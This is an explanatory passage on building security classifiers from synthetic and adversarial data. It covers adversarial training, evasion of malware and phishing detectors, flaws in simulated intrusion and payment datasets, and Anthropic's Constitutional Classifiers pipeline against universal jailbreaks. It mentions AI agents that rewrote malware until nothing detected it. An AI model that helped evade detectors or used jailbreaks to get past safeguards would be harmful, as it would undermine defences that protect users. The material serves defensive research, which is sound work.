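Here x is a training example, y is its label, and θ is the classifier's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier is. δ is a change to the example, and S is the set of changes an attacker could make. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change in S to each example, given the current weights. E averages these losses over the training data, and the outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

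Suppose the classifier gives a known attack a score of 0.9, and three permitted alterations of it score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. With the usual logarithmic loss, the original contributes only −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, so ordinary training on it changes the classifier very little. Adversarial training uses the lowest-scoring variant, which contributes −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61.

The label y stays the same throughout, which is correct only if the altered attack is still an attack. The builders therefore have to use what they know about attackers to define S, the set of allowed changes. For images, S often lets every pixel change by a tiny amount, and nearly any such change gives a valid image of the same thing. There is no equally simple rule for payments or programs.

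Full adversarial hardening generates new adversarial examples throughout training and takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training, according to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Versions that use less computation generate the examples once and retrain the model, or train it normally and finish with a few passes over altered examples.

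*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, still counts adversarial training among the few defences that have consistently held up in experiments. But training on many variants doesn't make up for a shortage of original attacks because, as *Phantomware* (2026) points out, a small malware collection also limits the diversity of the altered examples.

### Changing the numbers and changing the attack

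A classifier works on features, so the easy way to make an adversarial example is to change the features directly. Researchers call this a feature-space attack. A criminal can't edit the bank's list of numbers. They have to change the payments, and the bank then computes new features from whatever they did. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on changes to the real thing:

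- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker is able to make. A card thief chooses the amounts and the shops, but can't rewrite the cardholder's spending history.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the attack still does its job. A program must still run and do its damage, malicious traffic must obey the network protocol, and a fraudulent payment must still pay the criminal.
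- **Plausibility** means that the result looks normal to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives automatic steps that involve no machine learning, such as a filter that strips unused code from a program.

Changing feature values can easily break these rules, as a made-up fraud detector shows. It uses three features of a card's last 24 hours: the total spent T, the number of payments N and the average payment A. It computes −4 + 0.004T + 0.5N − 0.01A, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, and flags scores above 0.5.

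| Record | Total | Payments | Average | Score | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fraud | $900 | 6 | $150 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Only the total changed | $600 | 6 | $150 | 0.48 | No |
| Same total, average corrected | $600 | 6 | $100 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Same total, fewer payments | $600 | 4 | $150 | 0.25 | Yes |

The second record gets past the detector, but six payments that average $150 always add up to $900. If the thief really makes six payments totalling $600, the average falls to $100, and this detector finds small payments more suspicious. The fraud is flagged again. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If z is the attack, T(z) the modified attack and φ the calculation that turns either into features, then

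φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where x is the original list of features, δ the intended change and η the side effects. (T here stands for the modification, not the total.) In the example, δ takes $300 off the total and η takes $50 off the average.

The fourth record is possible and the detector misses it, but the thief now takes a third less. The features don't show whether a criminal would bother for $600, so a builder would have to ask a fraud investigator before training on it.

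Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real evasive variant can exist only if some permitted change to the features evades the classifier. So if the builders can show that no permitted change works, they are safe from such variants, provided that their list of permitted changes includes everything an attacker can do. But an evasive list of numbers doesn't always correspond to a real attack, as the second record shows. It guarantees one only when the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features.

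Researchers automatically modified malicious Android apps, keeping the malicious code intact, to show that real-world constraints on attacks don't protect a detector by themselves. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. Except for apps on which the modification software crashed, every detected app yielded a version that evaded detection. The same was true for a hardened detector, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The hardened detector also missed more unmodified malware. It caught 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps, while the ordinary detector caught 5,330.

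Shifting a text embedding can cause the same problem as applying SMOTE to embeddings, because the result may not correspond to any sentence. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls such shifts "only very crude proxies" for real rewording, so it also uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious text. This method is closely related to having a language model write jailbreaks from scratch.

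### Do impossible examples still help?

An impossible record might still be useful. If training raises the score of the second record in the table, it will probably also raise the score of the fourth, which resembles it. Impossible examples also take far less time to make. In the malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a realistic example took 45 seconds and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

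The study tested the idea on three tasks with seven data sets. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier normally, one or more with unrealistic altered examples, and one with realistic ones. They then attacked every classifier with a realistic method.

- **Text.** The unrealistic method swaps characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic one, TextFooler, swaps words for synonyms. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the data were film reviews, tweets labelled offensive or not, and news stories sorted by topic.
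- **Botnet traffic**, meaning traffic from networks of hijacked computers. The unrealistic method, PGD, follows the classifier's gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature. It ignores all rules about valid traffic. The realistic method, FENCE, also uses gradients but keeps related features consistent, such as packet counts and bytes.
- **Windows malware.** The realistic method, AIMED, modifies actual program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. PGD was one of three unrealistic methods. The other two searched by trial and error, one of them subject to written rules about valid files.

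The table gives the percentage of realistically altered examples that each classifier still got right.

| Data | Normal training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
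| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 75.4 to 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection in botnet detection, some in text classification and none in malware detection. Adding more of them didn't help. In text classification, character swaps never protected as well as synonym swaps, even with four times as many examples. In malware detection, going from 1,500 to 6,000 unrealistic examples made no difference.

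Whether the examples obeyed the rules did not determine whether they were useful. None of the PGD examples for botnets satisfied the known constraints on traffic, yet they worked. All the examples from the rule-following malware method satisfied its constraints, but they were useless. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked instead at whether the unrealistic changes resembled the realistic ones. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but only 0.39 for malware. For botnets, both methods also altered the same feature most, the bytes sent from a particular port. For malware, the realistic changes were much larger, at about 42 times the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified harmless file, against 0.02 times or less for the unrealistic ones.

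On text, the directions agreed well (0.89 and 0.92) and the changes were of similar size, but the character swaps clustered in a few places while the synonym swaps spread out. This fits the partial protection, but the explanation was made after the fact from three tasks that also differed in other ways. The botnet classifier received new adversarial examples throughout training, whereas the malware classifier was retrained on a single batch. The malware classifier was also a random forest, which has no gradients, so the PGD examples were built to fool a separate neural network.

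The botnet result may be less impressive than it looks. The 100% detection rate counts only altered attacks, so a detector that had become more likely to flag everything would also reach it. The reported AUCs can't rule that out because they don't depend on a threshold. On Rbot, the AUC was only 0.64 to begin with.

The figures in the table's right-hand column also benefit from the same tool having made both the training and test examples. *Phantomware* raises this objection to an earlier malware defence, whose performance against other alterations is therefore unknown. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested the text classifiers against a second synonym-swapping method. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy against that method from 18.5% to 45.0% on the tweets, so the protection carried over to a similar attack. But every "realistic" attack in the study came from a researcher's tool, so the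 results don't show how the classifiers would perform against alterations that criminals chose.

### Generative adversarial networks

A builder can also train a neural network to produce the new attacks. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that compete. The generator G turns random numbers u into artificial records. The discriminator D receives a mixture of real and artificial records and estimates the probability that each is real. Their shared objective is

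min over G of max over D of E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(u)))],

where x is a real record. D improves at telling the two apart, and G improves at fooling it. Ideally the competition ends when D can do no better than guess.

A builder can train a GAN only on the known attacks in fraud or intrusion data to produce more records like them. This is a more flexible substitute for SMOTE, because the new records don't have to lie on straight lines between old ones. If the builder also rewards the generator for getting attacks past a detector, it produces evasive variants for adversarial training.

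Both versions have the problems above. A discriminator trained on ten real attacks can memorise them, which leaves the generator with little guidance except to copy them. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output that work, so the smallest attack families are easily lost. And because the discriminator only measures resemblance to real records, a GAN could well produce a record that lists six payments of $150 and a total of $870. A builder can prevent this error by generating the payments and computing the total from them, but no such formula guarantees that a generated intrusion would work.

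Fooling its own discriminator is therefore a weak test of a generator. The records it generates need the same comparison as SMOTE's, against a strong classifier with a tuned threshold, on real attacks that were not used to make them.

### What real attackers do

Much of this research assumes an attacker who computes gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security practitioners haven't made adversarial defences a priority. Their team included people from Meta and Norton.

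Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority resembled nothing in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

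Attackers also face other defenses besides the classifier. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, including the repeated queries that many evasion methods need. Few events reach the deep-learning layer. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so attackers get little feedback to learn from.

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

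Later work largely agrees. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so it isn't independent evidence on that point.

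The phishing evidence has a gap because the pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who had optimised a page properly would have made the detector confident that it was harmless, so the page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients; perhaps they do, and nobody can show it yet.

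A crude page can still be harmful. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people phishing pages that had got past a company's commercial detector. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, but the best ones deceived most participants, including IT experts.

### The case for preparing for the worst

The standard reply is that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. Pierazzi and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Defences tested only against the attacks of their day also have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and circumvented seven, partly because some had only made gradients hard to use.

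Whether attackers use gradients may not matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This is slower than following a gradient but needs only the detector's verdicts. The espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 collection, whose AI agents rewrote malware until nothing detected it, did a version of this. Apruzzese and colleagues were right that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, but agents make persistent guessing much easier than it was in 2022.

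So some of the budget should go to the worst case, especially where attackers can test their work in private against a copy of the detector, as they can with antivirus software. Less should go to it where each attempt uses up a stolen card or gets an account banned. In both settings, a builder has to decide which changes to include in S, and the best guide is the real attacks that got past the detector.

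### Generated and observed evasion compared

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared visible changes found in real attacks with computed perturbations. The researchers tested phishing detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages, reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, and listed the visible changes they found, such as different colours or fonts in a company's logo. They then applied these changes to the pages of 110 brands, and separately applied small computed perturbations that people would hardly notice.

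A detector called Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the pages when they had imitation web addresses and unaltered logos. The computed perturbations reduced this to 58.8%, and the visible changes reduced it to 53.0%. For a second detector, PhishIntention, the corresponding figures were 23.9%, 21.0% and 18.6%. Training these detectors against the perturbations alone would therefore have prepared them for the less effective of the two attacks. The averages depend on the mix of changes, because Phishpedia's recall ranged from 11% on pages with no logo to 69% on pages with a rescaled one.

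About a quarter of the phishing pages that Phishpedia missed had logos that looked like the genuine ones, and many of these scored just below the detection threshold. Ji and colleagues think some attackers may be tuning their logos to stay below it. Ordinary differences in how pages display could have the same effect.

Many other misses did not depend on clever evasion. Nearly a fifth of Phishpedia's misses involved outdated logos. When Ji and colleagues added about a hundred real logo images to the roughly 3,000 that Phishpedia used for comparison, its recall on the brands it covered rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. That gain was larger than the entire loss from computed perturbations.

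Some evasion tactics seen in real attacks can't be reproduced by altering an example. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that got past every security layer at five companies over ten months and were reported by their recipients. One tactic was cloaking, in which a site shows a harmless page to security scanners and the phishing page to the victim. A classifier that receives only the harmless page has nothing to detect, however many variants of the phishing page it trained on. To study these messages, Boulila and colleagues had to build a system that visited the sites and got past the cloaking.

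## Simulating attacks in a test environment

Builders can carry out attacks on their own network and record what happens, instead of altering records of old attacks. They set up some computers as victims, run scripts that imitate ordinary users, launch attacks at known times and label the recorded traffic. Similarly, a payment simulator uses software agents, some acting as honest customers and others as thieves, and logs every payment with its label.

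Simulated data contains nobody's real emails or purchases, so its builders can publish it. They also know which events were attacks without waiting for a victim to notice. Unlike SMOTE, a simulation can include attacks that no customer has reported yet, and the builders can repeat them as often as they like. However, the simulator has to produce all the other traffic too, and small mistakes can reveal which events are attacks. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label but has little to do with the attack.

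### A simulated air force base

The best-known early data came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which tested intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the test network, the inside of which represented the fictional Eyrie Air Force Base. Programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to remote machines. Modified operating systems made a few real computers look like thousands. The laboratory matched the volume of traffic, the mix of services and the daily rhythm to measurements from a small real base.

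Attacks on a working base would have disrupted it, and recordings from one would have raised security and privacy concerns. The laboratory could share the simulated recordings freely, and more than 90 sites downloaded all or part of the 1998 set. Labeling the recordings meant marking every packet that belonged to each attack. Software did only part of this, so the staff made extensive corrections by hand.

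The 1998 results already showed that systems did poorly on new types of attack, even within the simulation. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a machine, and for break-ins from outside, the best systems detected roughly 80% of the attacks whose type appeared in the training data but less than 25% of those whose type was new. In 1999, the laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and every system completely missed ten of the types.

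McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had published little about how it validated the data. Nobody had shown that the simulated traffic resembled ordinary Air Force traffic, or that it would set off as many false alarms. It also lacked the malformed and unexplained packets found on any real network, which network engineers call "crud". McHugh left many of these questions open, and nobody measured how much they mattered until three years later.

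### A detector that should not have worked

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a detector that was deliberately too simple to be useful. It looks at one byte of each packet sent to open a connection. During training on harmless traffic, it records the values that byte takes, and afterwards it raises an alarm whenever a new value appears.

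The best version used the third byte of the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic, hour for hour, with real traffic from a university server, in both the training and the test data:

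| Byte examined | Attacks / false alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks / false alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Time to live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

The address trick worked because the simulation's harmless traffic contained only 29 outside client addresses. The real server had 24,924, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the recording. A new address is therefore suspicious in the simulation but normal on a public web server. With real traffic mixed in, the third byte no longer took any new values, so the detector raised no alarms. The first byte still exposed only one attack, which used forged addresses from an unassigned part of the internet, and those are sensible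 to flag.

Time to live is a counter in every packet that each router lowers by one. In many attack packets, it was one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the laboratory generated attacks and background on different physical machines. Other clues were also accidental. Only two mail connections in the simulation skipped the customary greeting, and both were attacks, whereas 3% of the real mail connections skipped it. One flood attack had faulty checksums, which a real version of the attack shouldn't have.

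These artefacts also inflated the results of serious detectors. LERAD, which Mahoney and Chan had built, learns rules about which values normally occur together in a connection. At 100 false alarms, it detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic, 49 of them for reasons that made sense given how the attack worked. When real traffic was mixed in, it detected 30, 25 of them for sensible reasons. The share of sensible detections rose from 56% to 83%, but their number fell by about half. Real traffic contains many oddities, which can hide genuine signs of an attack.

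This evidence is limited because the real traffic came from one university server and contained some attacks, and the judgement of which detections "made sense" was partly subjective. But the one-byte detector's result hardly depends on that judgement, and if a detector that crude can compete with the best systems, the test is too easy.

### Real background, simulated attacks

Mahoney and Chan thought the laboratory had simulated most of the attacks correctly, largely by running published attack code, but had simulated the harmless traffic less well. They therefore recommended keeping the simulated attacks and adding real background traffic.

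This works for an anomaly detector, which learns only from traffic presumed harmless, but it can mislead a classifier trained on labelled attacks. If all the harmless examples come from a real network and all the attacks from a laboratory, any difference between the two settings also predicts the label, and the classifier can learn those differences instead of the signs of an attack. Mahoney and Chan had to guard against a version of this problem. All their real traffic went to a single server, so for one detector they randomly replaced its address with those of the four simulated victims. They also changed other detectors so that no rule depended only on simulated data.

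*On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (2019) describes ID2T, a tool designed to avoid such mistakes when adding synthetic attacks to traffic. The paper distinguishes invalid traffic, which breaks a network protocol's rules, from inconsistent traffic, which is valid but doesn't match the background around it. Some inconsistencies can be detected only with knowledge of the particular network. The paper also counts "unrealistic cleanness" as a defect, so builders should be suspicious of a recording with no errors.

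### Why learned intrusion detectors were seldom used

By 2010, researchers had published many machine-learning intrusion detectors, often with excellent test results, but few organisations ran one. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They thought intrusion detection was harder for machine learning than the problems where it had succeeded.

Part of their argument is that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has seen than at recognising something new. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail and then has to recognise more of the same, whereas an anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and has to recognise attacks unlike anything it has seen. This would work if the training data covered all normal traffic, but network traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and from site to site.

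Errors also do much more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. Even a correct alarm may not help much, because an analyst who knows only that traffic is unusual still has to work out what happened and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Researchers also had hardly any good public data for testing, so a high score was weak evidence that a detector would work on a real network.

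They didn't dismiss machine learning here, but they advised researchers to choose a narrow target, specify which attackers they had in mind, and above all study individual cases to find out why a detector succeeds or fails.

Simulated attacks only partly answer the first objection. A classifier trained on them has examples of both classes, as a spam filter does, but its attack examples are limited to those that someone chose to stage. The other objections remain, and the one about data gets worse, because the same simulation supplies both the training attacks and the test attacks. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a doctoral thesis on network intrusion detection systems, still describes commercial use of learned detectors as rare and organisations as unsure whether they can rely on them. The more useful answer to Sommer and Paxson came from researchers who followed their advice and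 examined what the classifiers had learned.

### Mislabelled attacks in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CIC-IDS2017 partly to fix the problems of older data sets. Software agents trained on records of real people's network use produced the harmless traffic, and the institute chose the attacks from a security company's list of the most common ones. The data set has more than 2.8 million records in 15 classes. Each record summarises a flow, roughly one connection, in about 80 features such as its duration and the number of packets.

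Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined the raw packets and found errors at almost every stage of the data set's creation. One error was in the program that computed the flows. Under TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, a connection ends once both sides have sent a closing packet. The program ended the record at the first closing packet and put the remaining packets, usually two, into a second record. These fragments made up 25.9% of the data set, and each had the label of the connection it came from. A random forest could distinguish fragments of different attacks by header details that depended on the attack tools.

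The institute also labelled all traffic between attacker and victim within a certain time window as an attack, whether or not anything harmful happened. About two in three connections from the infected "bot" machines to their controller failed, and the random forest learned to recognise the reset packets of those failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Most of the records for two kinds of web attack contained no data from the attacker. One denial-of-service attack, DoS Hulk, didn't work as intended because its tool sent the server requests to close each connection, when the attack was meant to keep connections open.

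Engelen and colleagues repaired the program, separated real attacks from mere attempts, counted the attempts as harmless, and trained the random forest again. These were its F1 scores before and after the repair:

| Class | F1, original data | F1, corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by class size | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bot | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web attack: password guessing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Web attack: cross-site scripting | 0.18 | 0.79 |
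| Web attack: SQL injection | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The average didn't move, because harmless traffic and a few huge attack classes dominate it. Anyone who reported only the average, as many studies did, would have missed both the problem and the repair. (The last two rows rest on tiny test sets. Only three SQL injections were left to test on after the correction.)

The higher scores don't prove that the corrected data produce a better detector. The test data changed along with the training data, and the new bot classifier still relied on reset packets, although it now treated their absence as the sign of a bot. This odd pattern results from how often connections happened to fail in this particular simulation and from the decision to count the failed ones as harmless. For one slow denial-of-service attack, however, the classifier switched to the time between packets, which is what a human analyst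 would look at.

### The same faults in seven data sets

Flood's thesis, which builds on a 2024 paper with Engelen and others, examines seven widely used data sets and more than 65 kinds of attack. It lists six recurring faults: wrong labels, unclear labels, attacks with too little variety, attacks that collapsed because of a configuration mistake, features that accidentally reveal the attack, and variety that comes only from network glitches. Flood calls them "bad design smells", borrowing a programmers' term for signs of trouble that may turn out to be harmless.

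To find out whether the faults had affected published results, Flood reran several well-regarded experiments. One of them used LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks using ten features from each of the first ten packets of a connection. All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 had targeted the default page of the Apache web server. As a result, 97% of the server's replies to attackers totalled about 11,595 bytes, and no harmless connection had that total. A random forest with three features matched LUCID's accuracy of 99.7%. A detector that relies on the size of the default page could fail if an attacker picks a different page.

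UNSW-NB15, released in 2015, shares a flaw with the Lincoln data. Time-to-live values show which operating system a machine uses, and the attacked machines had a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received harmless traffic. Time-to-live and protocol were enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood could also make every attack evade the classifiers in one study by changing only these two features. The much more elaborate evasion method that the study had evaluated on this data did no better against the model it targeted and worse against others.

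The most dramatic result concerns CADE, a method for spotting attacks of a kind that was missing from training. Its original test used CIC-IDS2018, a successor to the 2017 data, and left the time of day among the features. Each attack had taken place within a narrow window, so the clock was a strong clue. Flood repeated the test with and without the timestamp, on the original data and on a version with corrected labels and features:

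| Attack missing from training | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing SSH passwords | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These are again F1 scores. With the original data, removing the timestamp nearly destroyed CADE's performance on two of the three attacks. With the corrected data, removing it made no difference for DoS Hulk and infiltration, but the score for password guessing fell to zero. It's hard to say from this how good CADE is, because it looks excellent or useless depending on which version of the simulation one uses.

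Another rerun shows that a supposedly new attack family can closely resemble those already in the training data. Researchers had used UNSW-NB15 to test whether a classifier could adapt to a new family from only 100 examples. Flood found near-identical connections under several of the family labels. After he removed these and the accidental clues, the adaptation method scored 83.5%, slightly below the 84.4% of an ordinary neural network that had trained for longer.

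SMOTE can't make up for a lack of variety either. CIC-IDS2017 contains 11 records of Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory. In eight of them the attacker sent 7,920 bytes, and the differences in the other three came from recording errors. Once Flood corrected the errors, all 11 records had the same value, and so did every synthetic example SMOTE made from them.

Flood also reviewed 38 papers from leading conferences and found that almost all of them used the data as supplied, with hardly any checks of the raw traffic. That doesn't mean their conclusions are wrong, and Flood acknowledges that the reruns cover too few studies for a general estimate. Some of the thesis's automatic checks also raise false alarms. One flagged about 20% of the classes in a data set held back for testing the checks, because it treated certain services as background traffic when real malware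 was using them.

### From one network to another

Shortcuts matter most when a classifier moves to a network where they no longer hold. The DoS Hulk attack appears in both the 2017 and the 2018 data. In the 2018 set, the initial window size (how much data a computer offers to receive at the start of a connection) is enough on its own to identify Hulk almost perfectly. In the 2017 set, a random forest given the same feature classified no Hulk connections correctly. What a classifier can learn about Hulk therefore depends on the laboratory that simulated it.

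*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, links the faults that Flood found to poor performance on working networks. Flood's case studies are weaker evidence for this link than the review suggests, because Flood reran experiments on benchmark data and didn't monitor any working network. The review also says that data from networks of smart devices transfer badly to company networks.

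One remedy is to vary the simulation. Flood varied the page size and the attacker's bandwidth to generate denial-of-service traffic for 60 combinations, where CIC-IDS2017 had only one. This lowered a measure of how many connections are practically identical from 0.98 to 0.62. It also allows a fairer test, since builders can train on some runs and test on others. Randomly splitting a single run puts near-copies of the training attacks in the test set.

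Another remedy is to restrict what the classifier can learn. Flood expressed knowledge about network traffic as formal rules, used adversarial training to make a neural network follow them, and then used verification software to prove that the trained network complied. This raised accuracy by more than 35% on data sets other than the one used for training. The result is encouraging and supports the previous section's argument that altered examples help when the builders know which changes matter. But both the training and the test attacks came from benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the network would detect real intruders.

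### Simulated payments and bank accounts

PaySim (Lopez-Rojas, Elmir and Axelsson, 2016) simulates a mobile-money service, which lets customers pay by phone. It models ordinary behaviour on transaction logs from a real service in an African country. The public data set has about 6.4 million transactions, of which 8,213 are fraudulent. The simulated thieves take over an account, transfer the money to another account and withdraw it as cash.

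The simulated thieves are easy to detect because they try to empty each account. A classifier can do well by comparing the transfer amount with the account balance, but it will learn little about a thief who takes $40 a week. The data's publishers warn users not to train on the balance columns, because the simulator cancels transactions it detects as fraud, which leaves traces in the balances.

Banks have far fewer reliable labels for money laundering than for card fraud, because nobody disputes a charge when money is laundered. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman et al., 2023) introduces AMLworld, a simulation of people, companies and banks in which some launder money. It records every illicit transfer, including chains across several banks that no single real bank could follow. The launderers move money in eight patterns, such as a cycle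 that returns it to its starting point. A classifier trained on AMLworld may become very good at detecting those eight patterns, but its score on the simulated data would not measure how well it detects others.

For the Bank Account Fraud data sets, presented in *Turning the Tables* (2022), Jesus and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on real applications for bank accounts, with added noise to protect the applicants. The relations between features therefore come from real fraud instead of a script, to the extent that the generator captured them. This avoids the crude rules of a simulator, but such generators can lose the smallest attack families.

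Much of the appeal of simulated data is that companies can use it without access to customers' records. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority offers synthetic data for product development through its Digital Sandbox, which may be the only way for a start-up with no transactions of its own to begin. A bank that has records of real fraud can also test whether simulated data helps. It can train one classifier on its own records and another on the same records plus simulated frauds, then compare them on last quarter's confirmed cases. A high score on PaySim or AMLworld alone mostly shows that the classifier has learned the simulator's rules.

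### Checks before training on simulated attacks

Most of the faults described above are cheap to find, and builders can look for them before they train anything:

- Read raw recordings from every attack class and confirm that an attack takes place. Flood grouped connections by destination port and by bytes sent and received, then read examples from each group, which is much quicker than reading them all.
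- Delete addresses, record numbers and timestamps, unless there is a good reason to think that real attackers share them.
- Train a small classifier on one feature at a time. If a single feature identifies an attack almost perfectly, someone should be able to explain why from the way the attack works. In payment data, try simple combinations too, such as the amount divided by the balance.
- Count the distinct values of each feature in the simulated harmless data and in a real sample. In real traffic, new values keep appearing. In the Lincoln data, they soon stopped.
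- Look for too little mess, and also for too much. Networks normally resend up to about 3% of TCP packets, but the figure was over 15% in CIC-IDS2017 and over 34% in another set, Bot-IoT, which makes identical attacks look varied.
- Make sure that the harmless users visit the same pages and services as the attackers. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the target.
- Count near-duplicates, and keep all the records from one run of an attack on the same side of the split between training and test data.
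- Report results for each attack family separately, and read the cases that the classifier gets wrong. Some will turn out to be errors in the labels.

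## Writing training examples with a language model

A harmful request to a chatbot is only text, so a language model can write thousands of them from a constitution, the written list of permitted and forbidden content. This takes less work than staging attacks on a test network, which requires machines, tools and people who know how to use them. However, the classifier will mostly learn about harms that someone thought to put on the list.

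Anthropic has documented this method in the most detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained safety classifiers to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There are too few known attempts to train on.

The main worry was universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a field. Someone without expertise could use one to get through a process with many steps, whereas a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would leave them stuck.

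### From a written policy to a classifier

The pipeline has six steps:

1. **Write the constitution.** The version for chemical weapons lists harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and a much longer set of harmless ones. The harmless set covers everyday chemistry, requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, and harmful requests about other things, such as making a fake ID. The last group looks odd, but this classifier has one job and leaves fake IDs to other safeguards.
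2. **Generate requests and answers.** An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write most of the harmful examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trains to be helpful but not to avoid harm. It writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. **Filter out refusals.** Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses. If refusals stayed in the data with the label "harmful", the classifier could learn that apologies are dangerous, so a second model removes them.
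4. **Vary the examples.** Software translates them, paraphrases them, changes the standing instructions that precede a conversation, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes.
5. **Add a benign pool.** Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests and answers. Anthropic didn't use its customers' conversations for this.
6. **Fine-tune.** Anthropic continued the training of an existing language model on the labelled examples. One classifier reads requests and another reads answers as Claude writes them, so that it can cut off a harmful answer partway.

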